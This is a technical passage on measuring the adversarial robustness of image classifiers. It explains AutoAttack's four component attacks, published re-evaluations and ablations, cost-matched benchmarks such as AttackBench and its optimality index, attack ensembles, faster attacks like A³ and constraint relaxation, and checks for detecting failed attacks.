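The margin loss, Square Attack's default, is a simple alternative to OTS because it already tracks the highest-scoring wrong class at every iteration. In Tariolle and Yger's runs of up to 15,000 iterations on ResNet-50, Square Attack with the margin loss succeeded on 98.7% of images both with and without OTS. With cross-entropy, adding OTS raised the success rate from 85.0% to 98.0%.

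Tariolle and Yger reply that the margin loss needs logits, while OTS needs only the identity of the wrong class with the highest score. But the difference between two classes' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so an attacker who receives all the probabilities can compute the margin exactly. OTS is more useful for an existing attack whose loss is hard to replace.

This targeting strategy did not help Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients from calls to the target model, and lowered its success rate on one network from 49% to 41%. On two adversarially trained networks, tested with 50 images, the strategy made no significant difference. For most of those images, the attack either succeeded within 100 iterations or failed after using its whole budget, so better targeting could have helped with only a few.

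### A rule by number of classes

If there are at most about ten wrong classes, the evaluator should target all of them. Ranking them by distance can still save time if the search stops at the first success.

For datasets with up to about a hundred classes, such as CIFAR-100, scoring every wrong class takes less compute than one targeted run. The evaluator can target the nine nearest classes, measuring distance in the norm that matches the threat model, and then check the selection by running attacks toward all the remaining classes on a few hundred of the inputs that survive. Suppose these extra attacks break six of 300 survivors, or 2%. If measured robust accuracy is 40%, it is overstated by about 0.8 points, and the full evaluation needs more than nine targets.

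With hundreds or thousands of classes, the evaluator can score the 100 classes with the highest logits by distance and target the nine nearest. The test on survivors should then score every class and target the next 20 or 30 by distance, because targeting all of them would take too much compute even on a sample. If the model's gradients may be misleading, or the defence may contain decoy classes that attract the search, some runs should target the classes with the highest logits and others should be untargeted.

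For a black-box attack that receives probabilities, the margin loss is the simplest choice regardless of the number of classes. If the attack cannot use this loss, the class with the second-highest probability on the unaltered image is a reasonable target.

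## How AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings

Evaluators can choose the loss, step rule and target classes badly, and developers testing their own defence have little reason to look for the settings that hurt it most. Croce and Hein noticed that even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could overstate robustness. They blamed the lack of a reliable procedure that needs no tuning for each new defence, and designed AutoAttack to be one.

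### What "parameter-free" means

The four attacks in AutoAttack have many parameters, but Croce and Hein call the attacks parameter-free because they chose the parameter values once and use them for every model. Each APGD run, for example, has 100 iterations.

The user supplies the model, the labelled test images, the norm and ε. The model must return logits and accept pixel values from 0 to 1. If it returns probabilities instead, the resulting figure can be misleading even when every attack setting is correct.

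The settings differ slightly between norms. Under ℓ∞ and ℓ2, AutoAttack makes one cross-entropy run and targets nine classes. The ℓ1 version, added in 2021, makes five cross-entropy runs and targets five classes.

### The four attacks

The first attack is a single untargeted APGD run with cross-entropy. It needs the least compute of the four, and its adaptive step size avoids the stalling seen in fixed-step PGD. It can still fail when large logits make the gradient vanish, or when it moves towards a class it can't reach within the perturbation budget.

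The second attack covers both of those failures. It makes nine APGD runs, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, and uses a targeted form of the DLR loss:

Targeted DLR = −( z_y − zₜ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )

The targeted DLR loss divides by the largest logit minus the average of the third and fourth largest, whereas plain DLR subtracts only the third largest. If the logits are 4, 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct and the third as the target, plain DLR's denominator would be 4 − 1 = 3, the same as the numerator. The loss would then stay at −1, with zero gradient, as long as the order of the logits didn't change. The targeted version's denominator is 3.5, which gives a loss of −0.86 that rises as the target's logit approaches the correct class's. Because the formula uses the fourth-largest logit, it needs at least four classes.

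FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, comes third. It looks for the nearest adversarial example instead of the highest loss within the limit. AutoAttack runs it for 100 iterations towards each of the same nine classes. An iteration works roughly as follows:

1. Compute the gap between the true class's logit and the target's, and the gradient of that gap.
2. Treat the gap as linear and find the nearest point where it would reach zero, using the distance formula that MALT uses to rank classes.
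3. Move there, with a pull towards the original image that keeps the search from drifting away.
4. If the model misclassifies the new point, save it if it is the closest so far, then move part of the way back to the original image and continue.

Suppose ε is 8/255 and FAB first estimates that the boundary is 6/255 away. The network is not quite linear, so the prediction at that distance is still correct. The next step crosses the boundary at 8.5/255, outside the limit. FAB saves that point, moves back to 7.5/255 and searches again from there. If it finds a misclassified point at 7.8/255, the image counts as broken.

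FAB is also unaffected by the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both the gap and its gradient by 100, which leaves the estimated distance unchanged. On the CIFAR-10 model whose large logits made cross-entropy ineffective, robust accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with that loss and 40.73% under FAB.

The original, untargeted FAB computes the gradient of every class's logit at each iteration, which takes too much computation with ImageNet's thousand classes. Croce and Hein therefore use a targeted version, which needs only the boundary between two classes. The targeted version also gave a lower robust accuracy than five restarts of the untargeted one on 29 of 32 CIFAR-10 models.

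The first three attacks need useful gradients, but the fourth, Square Attack, uses none. It changes a randomly placed square of the image, runs the model, and keeps the change if the loss improves. Under ℓ∞, it moves all the values of one colour within the square up or down together. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) designed these changes to keep the image near the edge of the allowed region, so most values differ from the original by about ε.

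The squares start at 80% of the image's area and shrink on a preset schedule, so the search moves from broad changes to fine adjustments. AutoAttack runs the search once, with 5,000 calls to the model. The schedule is designed for 10,000 calls, and Croce and Hein did not rescale it, so the search ends before it reaches the smallest squares.

### How survivors pass down the sequence

AutoAttack first removes the images that the model already misclassifies. It then runs the four attacks in the order above, applying each one only to the images on which all earlier attacks failed. Each attack starts again from the original image.

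An image therefore counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The following made-up example has five images, all classified correctly at first:

| Image | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| 2 | survives | broken | broken | survives |
| 3 | survives | survives | survives | broken |
| 4 | survives | survives | survives | survives |
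| 5 | survives | broken | survives | broken |
| Robust accuracy | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

Only image 4 is still classified correctly under all four attacks, so the combined robust accuracy is 20%, half the lowest figure for any single attack. Combining attacks with similar success rates lowers robust accuracy most when they break different images.

Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model that kept 33.61% accuracy under targeted APGD, 31.19% under FAB, and more than 59% under each of the other two attacks. Its accuracy under all four attacks combined was 29.35%.

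### What a surviving image costs

Melamed and colleagues counted the passes for an image that survives to the end:

| Attack | Backward passes | Forward passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| APGD, nine targets | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| FAB, nine targets | 900 | 1,827 | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| All four | 1,900 | 7,827 | 9,727 |

FAB makes two forward passes in each of its 100 iterations and three more per target, so nine targets take 9 × (200 + 3) = 1,827 forward passes. Square Attack accounts for just over half the total.

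MALT needs about 1,900 passes for the same image. The five-to-one ratio is the worst case for AutoAttack, which needs at most 200 passes when its first attack succeeds. On four CIFAR-100 models, where early attacks succeeded on more images, Melamed and colleagues measured a speed-up of 3.4 to 3.9 times. AutoAttack is slowest on the most robust models. MALT needs fewer passes but offers less protection against misleading gradients, because all its runs depend on gradients.

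### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of which appeared at leading conferences. Of the 49 models without a random component, 48 were less robust than their papers reported, and the other came within 0.03 points of its reported figure. The study's introduction mentions two exceptions, but it seems to describe an earlier version of AutoAttack.

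Thirteen of the 49 models lost more than 10 points of robust accuracy, and eight lost more than 30. One digit classifier fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. A CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.45%, below the 44.04% of Mądry's older network, which it had appeared to outperform.

Some of the reported figures came from subsets of the test data, and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few models, so small differences mean little. Neither problem could plausibly explain a loss of 30 points. Extra computation probably doesn't explain it either, because AutoAttack's budget was similar to the average budget in the original evaluations.

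The same study shows how each attack would have done alone:

| Attack | Models (of 49) on which it beat the reported figure | Largest gap to the best single attack |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 21 | 89 points |
| APGD, targeted | 45 | 12 points |
| FAB | 39 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 | 70 points |

Targeted APGD is the strongest and most dependable of the four attacks. Each of the other three failed badly on at least one model that another attack broke easily.

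### What each attack added in 2025

Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More?*, added AutoAttack's components one at a time and recorded the success rate and average number of passes, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four models. The table shows two of the models under ℓ∞ at 8/255. The first is a wide residual network with adversarial training. The second uses k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations win, so the output jumps and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to nearby points. The success rates are shares of all 1,000 images.

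| Attacks run | Robust model: success | Passes | k-winners model: success | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% | 142 |
| + APGD, targeted | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% | 629 |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% | 1,267 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% | 1,818 |

On the robust model, FAB and Square Attack used 78% of the passes and broke no further images. The number of passes each adds is proportional to the number of images that survive the two APGD attacks. With 67.8% surviving, FAB should add 0.678 × 2,727, or about 1,849 passes per image, and it added 1,850. Square Attack should add 3,390 and added 3,393.

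On the other two adversarially trained models, the last two attacks together broke at most one more image in a thousand. On the k-winners model, FAB again broke no additional images, but Square Attack broke 109 of the 244 that had survived the earlier attacks.

Melis and colleagues also switched random starting points on and off, which changed the final success rate by about 0.1 points or less on the three adversarially trained models. Averaging gradients over repeated runs, a technique used against randomised defences, had similarly small effects. This is weak evidence about such defences, because none of the four models relies on randomness. The number of passes also barely rose with averaging on, from 196 to 197 for the first attack, so the test can't have involved much averaging.

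### Why the order changes an attack's apparent gain

In the five-image example, targeted APGD breaks two images that the first attack missed, FAB adds none and Square Attack adds one. If the attacks run in reverse, Square Attack breaks three images, FAB adds one, and both versions of APGD add none. The combined robust accuracy is 20% either way, so the order affects only the compute used and how many broken images are credited to each attack.

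The effect can be large on real models. Croce and Hein tested a k-winners model with an ordinary accuracy of 79.28%. Square Attack alone lowered this to 20.44%, a drop of 58.8 points. Targeted APGD alone lowered it to 32.34%, and all four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%. Square Attack usually runs last, so it could have added at most 13.8 points to the total drop. If it had run first, the three gradient-based attacks together would have added only 1.9 points.

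FAB is also effective on its own, even though its contribution in the ablation was zero. On the CIFAR-10 model that came out most robust in 2020, FAB alone cut accuracy from 89.69% to 60.12%, while targeted APGD cut it to 59.54%. FAB adds so little when run third because targeted APGD has usually broken the same images already.

Evaluators who want to know what an attack contributes should run all four on the full test set, which the software has a mode for, and save the results for each image. They can then calculate how much each attack adds in any order, or count the images that only one attack breaks. That count can mislead when attacks overlap. If FAB and targeted APGD broke exactly the same images, each would have a unique contribution of zero, and an evaluator who dropped both for that reason could lose most of the successes.

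Running the attacks that need less computation first makes sense regardless of which attack gets credit for breaking an image. Square Attack needs the most computation on images that survive it, and running it last gives it the fewest images to process.

### Waste or insurance

Melis and colleagues recommend using only the two APGD attacks on standard robust models, and all four attacks when an evaluator suspects that the gradients are misleading. The 2020 results support the first recommendation. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, all four attacks together gave a robust accuracy only 0.01 to 0.24 points lower than targeted APGD alone. Scionis and colleagues also matched or beat AutoAttack on most models with sets of attacks that include neither FAB nor Square Attack.

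The second half is harder to follow, because evaluators often don't suspect gradient masking until Square Attack succeeds where the other attacks failed. Developers can cause masking without intending to, and those who most need the warning may be the least likely to run the attack.

Square Attack also helps on models with no known masking. On eight of the nine digit classifiers in the 2020 study, it gave a robust accuracy 0.6 to 5.6 points lower than the best gradient-based attack did, and on the ninth the two tied at zero. Without Square Attack, the evaluation would have overstated the robust accuracy of most of these models by more than the usual gap between adjacent models on a leaderboard.

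The case for FAB is weaker. It broke no images on the 2020 k-winners model, where accuracy under FAB equals the model's ordinary accuracy. It was worth running on the CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy it reduced to 31.19%, because FAB succeeded and targeted APGD failed on at least 2.4% of the test images. An evaluator who has to save time should drop FAB before Square Attack.

An evaluator can save compute by running the last two attacks on a random sample. If 6,800 of 10,000 images survive both APGD attacks, running FAB and Square Attack on all of them would take about 52.5 million passes, while running them on 300 would take about 2.3 million. If neither attack breaks any of the 300, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the two would break fewer than 1% of the survivors, which is less than 0.7 points of robust accuracy. If they break several, the full run is worth doing. A leaderboard entry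 needs the full run regardless, because models often differ by less than 0.7 points.

Even the full run may overestimate robustness. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 calls and ten restarts on their k-winners model, the model's robust accuracy fell from 20.44% to 8.0%, though they used only 500 images for the longer attack. The fixed budget was enough to show that the defence was weak, but it gave a robust accuracy more than twice as high as the longer attack did.

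### Versions for randomised models and larger budgets

The documentation on Ecosyste.ms' *AutoAttack* page lists three alternatives to the standard version. The first is for models whose output varies from run to run. It runs untargeted APGD once with cross-entropy and once with DLR, and at every iteration it averages 20 gradients computed at the same point. Averaging steers the attack toward changes that work across many random draws rather than just one. With 100 iterations per run, the two runs together require 4,000 forward and 4,000 backward passes.

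This version omits FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that the model often classifies them correctly on the next random draw. On one randomised model in Croce and Hein's 2020 study, FAB reduced accuracy to 63.07%, while APGD with cross-entropy reduced it to 11.69%. Croce and Hein ran each adversarial example through the model five times and, for each image, kept the example that fooled the model most often. They found all nine randomised models less robust than reported, seven of them by more than 10 percentage points.

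The randomised version also omits Square Attack, so it has no safeguard against misleading gradients. Adapting Square Attack to randomness may not fix this. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found that a simple randomised ensemble of models that mask their gradients easily defeats Square Attack.

AutoAttack+, the second alternative, is for larger budgets. It runs untargeted APGD with five restarts for each of its two losses, adds untargeted FAB with five restarts, and keeps the targeted attacks and Square Attack. Until August 2020, the standard version also used untargeted DLR and FAB. Croce and Hein then switched to the targeted forms to handle datasets with many classes and get faster, more accurate results. AutoAttack+ brings back untargeted FAB, which takes more computation when there are many classes, so it is poorly suited to ImageNet. It also leaves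 Square Attack at 5,000 calls, so the extra computation goes to gradient-based attacks and would add little to the evaluation of a model like the k-winners one.

The third alternative, a custom run, lets the user choose the attacks and their settings. Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack ties the quality of the result to a set amount of computation, so a user with little computation can't get an approximate result and one with plenty can't improve on the standard one. A custom run partly answers this, but it gives no guidance on where extra passes would help most, and the user must choose parameters again. It is best treated as an addition to the standard run. The evaluator can report the standard result for comparison, run the extra attacks on the inputs that the standard attacks failed to break, and report the lower figure alongside it with the settings that produced it.

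## Comparing attacks at equal cost

Evaluators who want to supplement AutoAttack's standard run have many attacks to choose from, and papers that introduce an attack usually report that it beats its predecessors. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) argues that these results can't be combined into a ranking because the papers use different models, code and amounts of computation.

Suppose an older attack lowers a model's robust accuracy to 52.0% in one run, and a new attack lowers it to 50.8% with five restarts. If the older attack reaches 50.7% with five restarts, the new attack's whole advantage came from the extra runs. Tuning can have the same effect. Developers who try ten step sizes on the test model and report only the best may list 200 passes per image when they used 2,000, while the older attack ran once with its default settings.

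### Units of cost

Iterations are the easiest unit to count, but some attacks do more work per iteration than others. Suppose three attacks break the same images, and that a forward pass takes 1 millisecond and a backward pass 2:

| Attack | Iterations | Passes per iteration | Total passes | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 forward, 1 backward | 200 | 300 ms |
| B | 80 | 2 forward, 1 backward | 240 | 320 ms |
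| C | 250 | 1 forward | 250 | 250 ms |

B needs the fewest iterations, A the fewest passes and C the least time. Some papers count only gradient computations, which would put C's total at zero. C is also the only one of the three that an attacker without access to gradients could run, and it requires 250 calls to the target.

In practice, too, an attack can use fewer passes than another and still take much longer to run. In an ℓ1 test on ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues found that APGD took three times as long as PDPGD, another gradient-based attack, even though APGD used 1,366 passes and PDPGD used 1,998. They attribute the longer run time to APGD's original code and the search over ε that they had added to it.

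Run time also depends on how many images the computer processes at once. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, APGD took 711.5 seconds and PGD took 281.8 seconds with batches of 128 images. Cinà and colleagues report in an extended version of the paper (2024) that both attacks took 10.0 seconds with one image at a time. However, the two tests may have timed different implementations.

The number of passes is a better unit than run time for comparing results from different papers, because it doesn't change with the hardware. Forward and backward passes are best reported separately, since a backward pass usually takes longer. Run time is still worth reporting, because evaluators can use it to judge whether they have time to run the attack.

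### One limit for 102 implementations

AttackBench limits every attack to 2,000 passes per image, enough for 1,000 iterations of ordinary PGD. Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' original authors. They attacked five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, some without defences. They kept each attack's default settings apart from changes needed to fit the limit.

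To enforce the limit without rewriting the attacks, they placed a counter between each attack and the model. Once an attack has used its 2,000 passes, the counter returns only correct predictions and zero gradients, so the code keeps running but makes no more progress. The counter also saves the smallest successful change so far, because some implementations return their last attempt instead of their best.

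Attacks such as APGD work at a fixed ε, so AttackBench has to search for the smallest ε at which they succeed. It allows ten trials per image and limits each to about 100 iterations to keep the total within the budget. Under ℓ∞, the first trial is at ε = 1/255. If the attack fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 but succeeds at 8/255, the other six trials repeatedly halve the interval between 4/255 and 8/255. The targeted and untargeted versions of APGD came first and second under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, even though such short trials ought to put fixed-ε attacks at a disadvantage.

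Cinà and colleagues report five programming errors. The three they describe all crash the attack. One library's version of DeepFool, for instance, can look up a class number that doesn't exist. Other problems produce a plausible but poor result, so users are less likely to notice them. Some versions of FAB and the CW attack use two backward passes to compute the gradients of two logits separately, when they need only the gradient of the difference, which takes one.

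Default settings caused some of the largest gaps. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD scored 90.9% on AttackBench's measure of attack strength, while the version in the ART library scored 26%. ART's version makes five random starts at each ε instead of one, so it can run out of passes before it tries the smaller values. It might do well with a higher pass limit.

On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original APGD scored 39.1% with the cross-entropy loss, while another library's version scored 97.0% with the DLR loss. Cinà and colleagues didn't test whether the difference in loss explains the whole gap. A user who downloads "APGD" could get either version.

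### The Attack Optimality Index

The scores come from a measure that Cinà and colleagues call "optimality" and Scionis and colleagues call the Attack Optimality Index, or AOI. It compares an attack's curve of robust accuracy against ε with the best curve known for the same model. To build the best-known curve, the evaluator takes, for each image, the smallest successful change that any attack in the pool has found. The index is

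AOI = ( a · ε₀ − S ) / ( a · ε₀ − S* )

Here a is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the smallest limit at which the best-known curve reaches zero. S is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and S* is the area under the best-known curve over the same range. The product a · ε₀ is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds below ε₀.

For example, a model might have an accuracy of 1 and a range of 10, measured in steps of 1/255. If the best-known curve has an area of 4 and the attack's curve has an area of 4.6, the index is (10 − 4.6)/(10 − 4) = 5.4/6 = 0.90. The attack achieved 90% of the whole pool's reduction in area. AttackBench ranks attacks by their average index over its models.

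The reference is the best result from the pool of attacks, which may be far from the true optimum. If someone adds an attack that cuts the best-known area from 4 to 3.5 and leaves ε₀ at 10, the first attack's index drops to 5.4/6.5 = 0.83, although its own results haven't changed. Overly high scores are a more dangerous error. AttackBench contains only gradient-based attacks, so on a model with misleading gradients they may all miss the same adversarial examples and still get high scores.

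A small difference in the index can also correspond to a larger difference in robust accuracy. On one ImageNet model under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues' largest ensemble scored 99.37% and AutoAttack scored 99.55%. At the usual ε, the model's robust accuracy was 33.1% under the ensemble and 32.2% under AutoAttack.

### Building an ensemble greedily

None of AttackBench's attacks reached an average index of 100%, which suggests combining several. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) presents AutoAE, a method for dividing a budget among attacks. AutoAE starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the pairing of attack and iteration count that breaks the most new images per iteration.

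Suppose three candidates have been run on 100 images:

| Candidate | Iterations | Images broken | New images per iteration, first choice | New images per iteration, second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 1–40 | 0.80 | – |
| Q | 100 | 1–55 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| R | 100 | 31–60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

AutoAE selects P first. It then selects R, which breaks the fewest images on its own but adds 20 to P's total, while Q would add 15. Q would then add nothing more, so AutoAE stops with 60 images broken in 150 iterations.

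Liu, Peng and Tang prove that AutoAE's success rate is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best that any ensemble from the same pool could reach in the same number of iterations. This guarantee is loose, since AutoAE might break only 38% of the images when the best ensemble would break 60%. It also applies only to the model and images used to build the ensemble.

The tests on other models are therefore more informative. Liu, Peng and Tang built one ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each on a single CIFAR-10 model well below the top of its leaderboard. They then ran both unchanged on 45 stronger defences, some of them for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In all but one case, robust accuracy was at least as low as under AutoAttack and an earlier automatic method. But the gains were small. On the first ten CIFAR-10 models in their ℓ∞ results, robust accuracy under AutoAE was 0.01 to 0.09 points lower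 than under AutoAttack. AutoAE's main benefit is therefore its smaller budget of at most 1,000 iterations per image, which excludes the computation needed to build the ensemble.

### Ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes

Scionis and colleagues use the same greedy idea with three changes. They count passes instead of iterations, choose the allocation that works best on average over 17 models, and aim for a high AOI over the whole curve instead of success at one ε. The smallest ensemble for ℓ∞ uses 800 of its 4,000 passes on FMN, a minimum-norm attack, and the other 3,200 on minimum-norm versions of APGD, including 1,800 on restarts. The larger ensembles extend the smaller ones, so a user can start with 4,000 passes and add more later.

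They tested the ensembles on 13 models that had played no part in the allocation. The average AOI on these models stayed within 0.4 points of the average on the original 17, so the allocation wasn't fitted too closely to the models used to build it. The next table shows on how many of the 13 the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack:

| Norm | AOI, 4,000 passes | AOI, 12,000 passes | Robust accuracy at customary ε, 12,000 passes |
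|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 5 |

The ℓ2 result is the most convincing. Even with 4,000 passes, the ensemble gave a robust accuracy at least as low as AutoAttack's on all 13 models. On seven of the eight CIFAR-10 models, that was fewer passes than AutoAttack, which used between 5,872 and 7,006 per image.

Under ℓ∞, by contrast, the ensembles' 12,000 passes left robust accuracy an average of 0.2 points higher than AutoAttack did, and AutoAttack never used more than 6,691 passes. An evaluator who wants only robust accuracy at 8/255 has little reason to switch to the ensembles. However, those 12,000 passes give the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, while AutoAttack must be rerun for each ε.

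The AOI comparison also has a weakness, because Scionis and colleagues had to estimate AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between ten measured points. Where the real curve falls below these lines, the estimate makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

Building the ensembles also takes a lot of compute. For ℓ∞, the pool has four attacks, counting each APGD loss separately, and each attack has up to 15 runs of 1,000 passes per image. On 1,000 images and 17 models, this takes up to about a billion passes, the equivalent of about 170 AutoAttack evaluations at 6,000 passes per image. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their budgets exclude this compute. Users of the finished ensembles don't have to repeat the construction, but anyone who builds a new ensemble for another kind of data would.

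The nested budgets can save computation when a developer wants to know whether a new model beats an old one. More passes can only lower a model's measured curve. If the new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below the old model's curve after 12,000 on the same images, the developer can reject the new model without running the other 8,000.

### Giving up on the hardest images

An attack can also save computation by skipping images that are unlikely to fail. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* that the margin loss helps identify them. Their attack, A³, sorts the images by loss before each restart and skips a growing share of those with the lowest loss. Runs also lengthen from 25 iterations to 50. Skipped images count as robust, so the model looks more robust than it is if any of them could have been attacked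 successfully. A³ also records which initial changes to the logits led to successes in the first run and favours similar ones in later runs.

On nearly 50 models, A³ gave a robust accuracy about 0.1 points lower than AutoAttack on average, with 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes. The averages conceal four CIFAR-10 defences on which the saving was much smaller:

| Defence | Robust accuracy, ordinary PGD | Robust accuracy, A³ | Forward saving | Backward saving |
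|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Scatter | 54.63% | 36.31% | 2.7× | 1.5× |
| Interpolation | 66.72% | 36.21% | 2.6× | 1.5× |
| Sensible | 56.04% | 34.00% | 2.7× | 1.5× |
| Regularization | 52.77% | 0.89% | 1.4× | 2.1× |

Ordinary PGD greatly overestimates the robustness of all four models. On the first three, A³ needed about 11 million forward passes for the whole test set, compared with roughly 3 to 4.5 million on most of the other CIFAR-10 models. On the fourth, AutoAttack was already quick because it succeeded early on almost every image. A tenfold saving is therefore not a safe assumption when evaluating an unfamiliar defence.

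The models were not properly held out either. Liu, Cheng and colleagues based the two ideas on studies of 16 defences, and most of those defences reappear in the main test. They also came first among 1,681 teams in a 2021 competition, which is better evidence that the method transfers because the organisers chose the models.

### Stepping outside the limit

The largest claimed saving comes from the constraint-relaxation (CR) attack, which Pan, Wu and colleagues published in 2025 in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*. CR lets the search leave the allowed region temporarily to try to get past a local peak that traps ordinary PGD.

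CR targets a few likely wrong classes in turn, spending up to 150 iterations on each in five blocks of 30. With ε at 8/255, the step size in the first block is 4/255. The change to each pixel may reach 12/255 for the first ten iterations and 8/255 after that, except for one iteration when the limit drops to 4/255 to pull the search back inwards. In the second block the step size halves, so the wider limit is 10/255 and the narrower one 6/255. After every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to the original limit of 8/255 and tests that copy, so every success it reports is valid.

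Pan and colleagues tested CR on 105 RobustBench models. It gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of them, with 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes.

Luck explains only some of the extra successes. On one CIFAR-10 model, CR broke 18 images that AutoAttack had missed. Pan and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on those images with 100 different random seeds, and it failed on ten of them every time. Still, 18 images out of 10,000 are a gain of only 0.18 percentage points.

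Relaxing the limit explains little of the saving in computation. Without the relaxation, robust accuracy under CR rose by only 0.12 to 0.27 points on the six models tested. CR saves much of its computation by targeting few classes and, from the second restart on, attacking only images that were close to being misclassified.

CR also leaves out Square Attack, and this inflates its saving in forward passes. On the same CIFAR-10 model, AutoAttack used an average of 5,344 forward passes, about 51 times as many as CR's 104. Square Attack accounted for at least 3,387 of AutoAttack's passes, and without those the ratio would be about 19. APGD with the DLR loss, AutoAttack's strongest part, came within 0.05 points of the full AutoAttack result when run alone, using 1,291 forward and backward passes in total. CR used 166, about one-eighth as many.

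All 105 models came from leaderboards of defences that had held up under AutoAttack. Pan and colleagues used the same settings for every model but don't say they chose them on a separate set. They also didn't report results on a defence like k-winners-take-all, where Square Attack broke many images that the gradient-based attacks had missed. CR's saving is well supported for conventional adversarially trained models but untested for defences whose gradients are a poor guide for attacks.

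### Checking a claimed saving

Evaluators can compare two attacks on their own model by running both on the same few hundred images and using a counter like AttackBench's to record how many passes each attack needs to make the model misclassify each image. They can then plot robust accuracy against the number of passes allowed. The curves may cross. If attack X leaves robust accuracy at 55% after 500 passes and 54% after 5,000, while attack Y leaves it at 58% and then 52%, X is better for a quick comparison of many models and Y for a final figure. The total should include any passes spent choosing an attack's settings for this model.

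Running a fast attack first and then all of AutoAttack on the survivors saves no compute on a robust model. In the CIFAR-10 example, 67.55% of images survive the fast attack, CR, and AutoAttack needs another 9,727 passes for each of them. The average is 6,737 passes per image, slightly more than the 6,666 for AutoAttack alone. Running only Square Attack, and only on a random sample of the survivors, keeps most of the compute saved by using CR instead of AutoAttack.

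## Checking whether the attack failed

A robust accuracy of 60% may mean that 60% of the images have no adversarial example within the limit, or that the attack failed to find examples that exist for many of them. A few quick checks help distinguish these cases, because a working attack behaves in certain ways on any model.

### Four checks, cheapest first

The quickest check is for zero gradients. The evaluator computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels for a few dozen images and counts the images whose gradient is zero in every entry. This takes one forward and one backward pass per image. PGD can't move an image whose gradient is zero, so a full attack isn't worth running until the loss is fixed. Passing this check doesn't rule out a failed attack, because a non-zero gradient can still point the wrong way.

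The evaluator then removes the perturbation limit, which under ℓ∞ means setting ε to 255/255. The attacker can now turn a photograph of a cat into any photograph of a dog, so every image has an adversarial example and accuracy should fall to 0%. If the model still classifies an image correctly, the search failed on that image. For the test to be fair, the steps have to be large enough, since 20 steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by only 40/255.

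The evaluator then returns to the normal ε and doubles the number of iterations to test for convergence. A steady result is reassuring only if the attack has passed the first two checks, because a stuck attack also gives a steady result.

Finally, a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, because the white-box attacker has the same information plus the gradients. If Square Attack, AutoAttack's safeguard against misleading gradients, breaks many images that survived the gradient-based attacks, the gradients were misleading or those attacks were badly set up. A small gap is weaker evidence, since Square Attack also did better by up to a few points on digit classifiers with no known gradient masking. If the black-box attack breaks nothing new, the gradients may still be misleading, because random search often misses adversarial examples.

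### Two ballot readers that failed

*Busting the Paper Ballot* illustrates the first two checks with results from undefended networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble. At ε = 255/255, a ResNet-20 whose training data included borderline marks had an accuracy of 16.6% under both PGD and PGD with momentum, and 64.4% under APGD. A second ResNet-20, trained only on clear marks, kept 100% accuracy under all three attacks.

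PGD's result was 16.6% at every limit from 4/255 to 255/255, which suggests that the attack never changed the surviving images. The gradient at the first step was also zero for 179 of 1,000 clearly marked or empty bubbles on the first network and for all 1,000 on the second. These gradients were zero because the logits were very large, which causes numerical problems in the cross-entropy loss. For one borderline mark, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, so the probabilities rounded to exactly 1 and 0.

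The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so the researchers used only its numerator, which is the margin loss. The first network's accuracy then fell to 0% at a limit of 4/255. The second network's accuracy also reached 0% at 255/255, but it was still 100% at 8/255 and 99.5% at 16/255. So the original attack's results at small limits were wrong for the first network and apparently right for the second. When a check fails, the evaluator has no evidence for the reported figure, which may still be correct.

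### Six indicators of failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed six automatic tests, each with its own repair:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the software can't compute it | Use a smooth stand-in for the faulty part |
| Unstable predictions | The loss jumps between almost identical inputs | Average over many nearby inputs or random draws |
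| Silent success | The last point fails, but an earlier one fooled the model | Return the best point |
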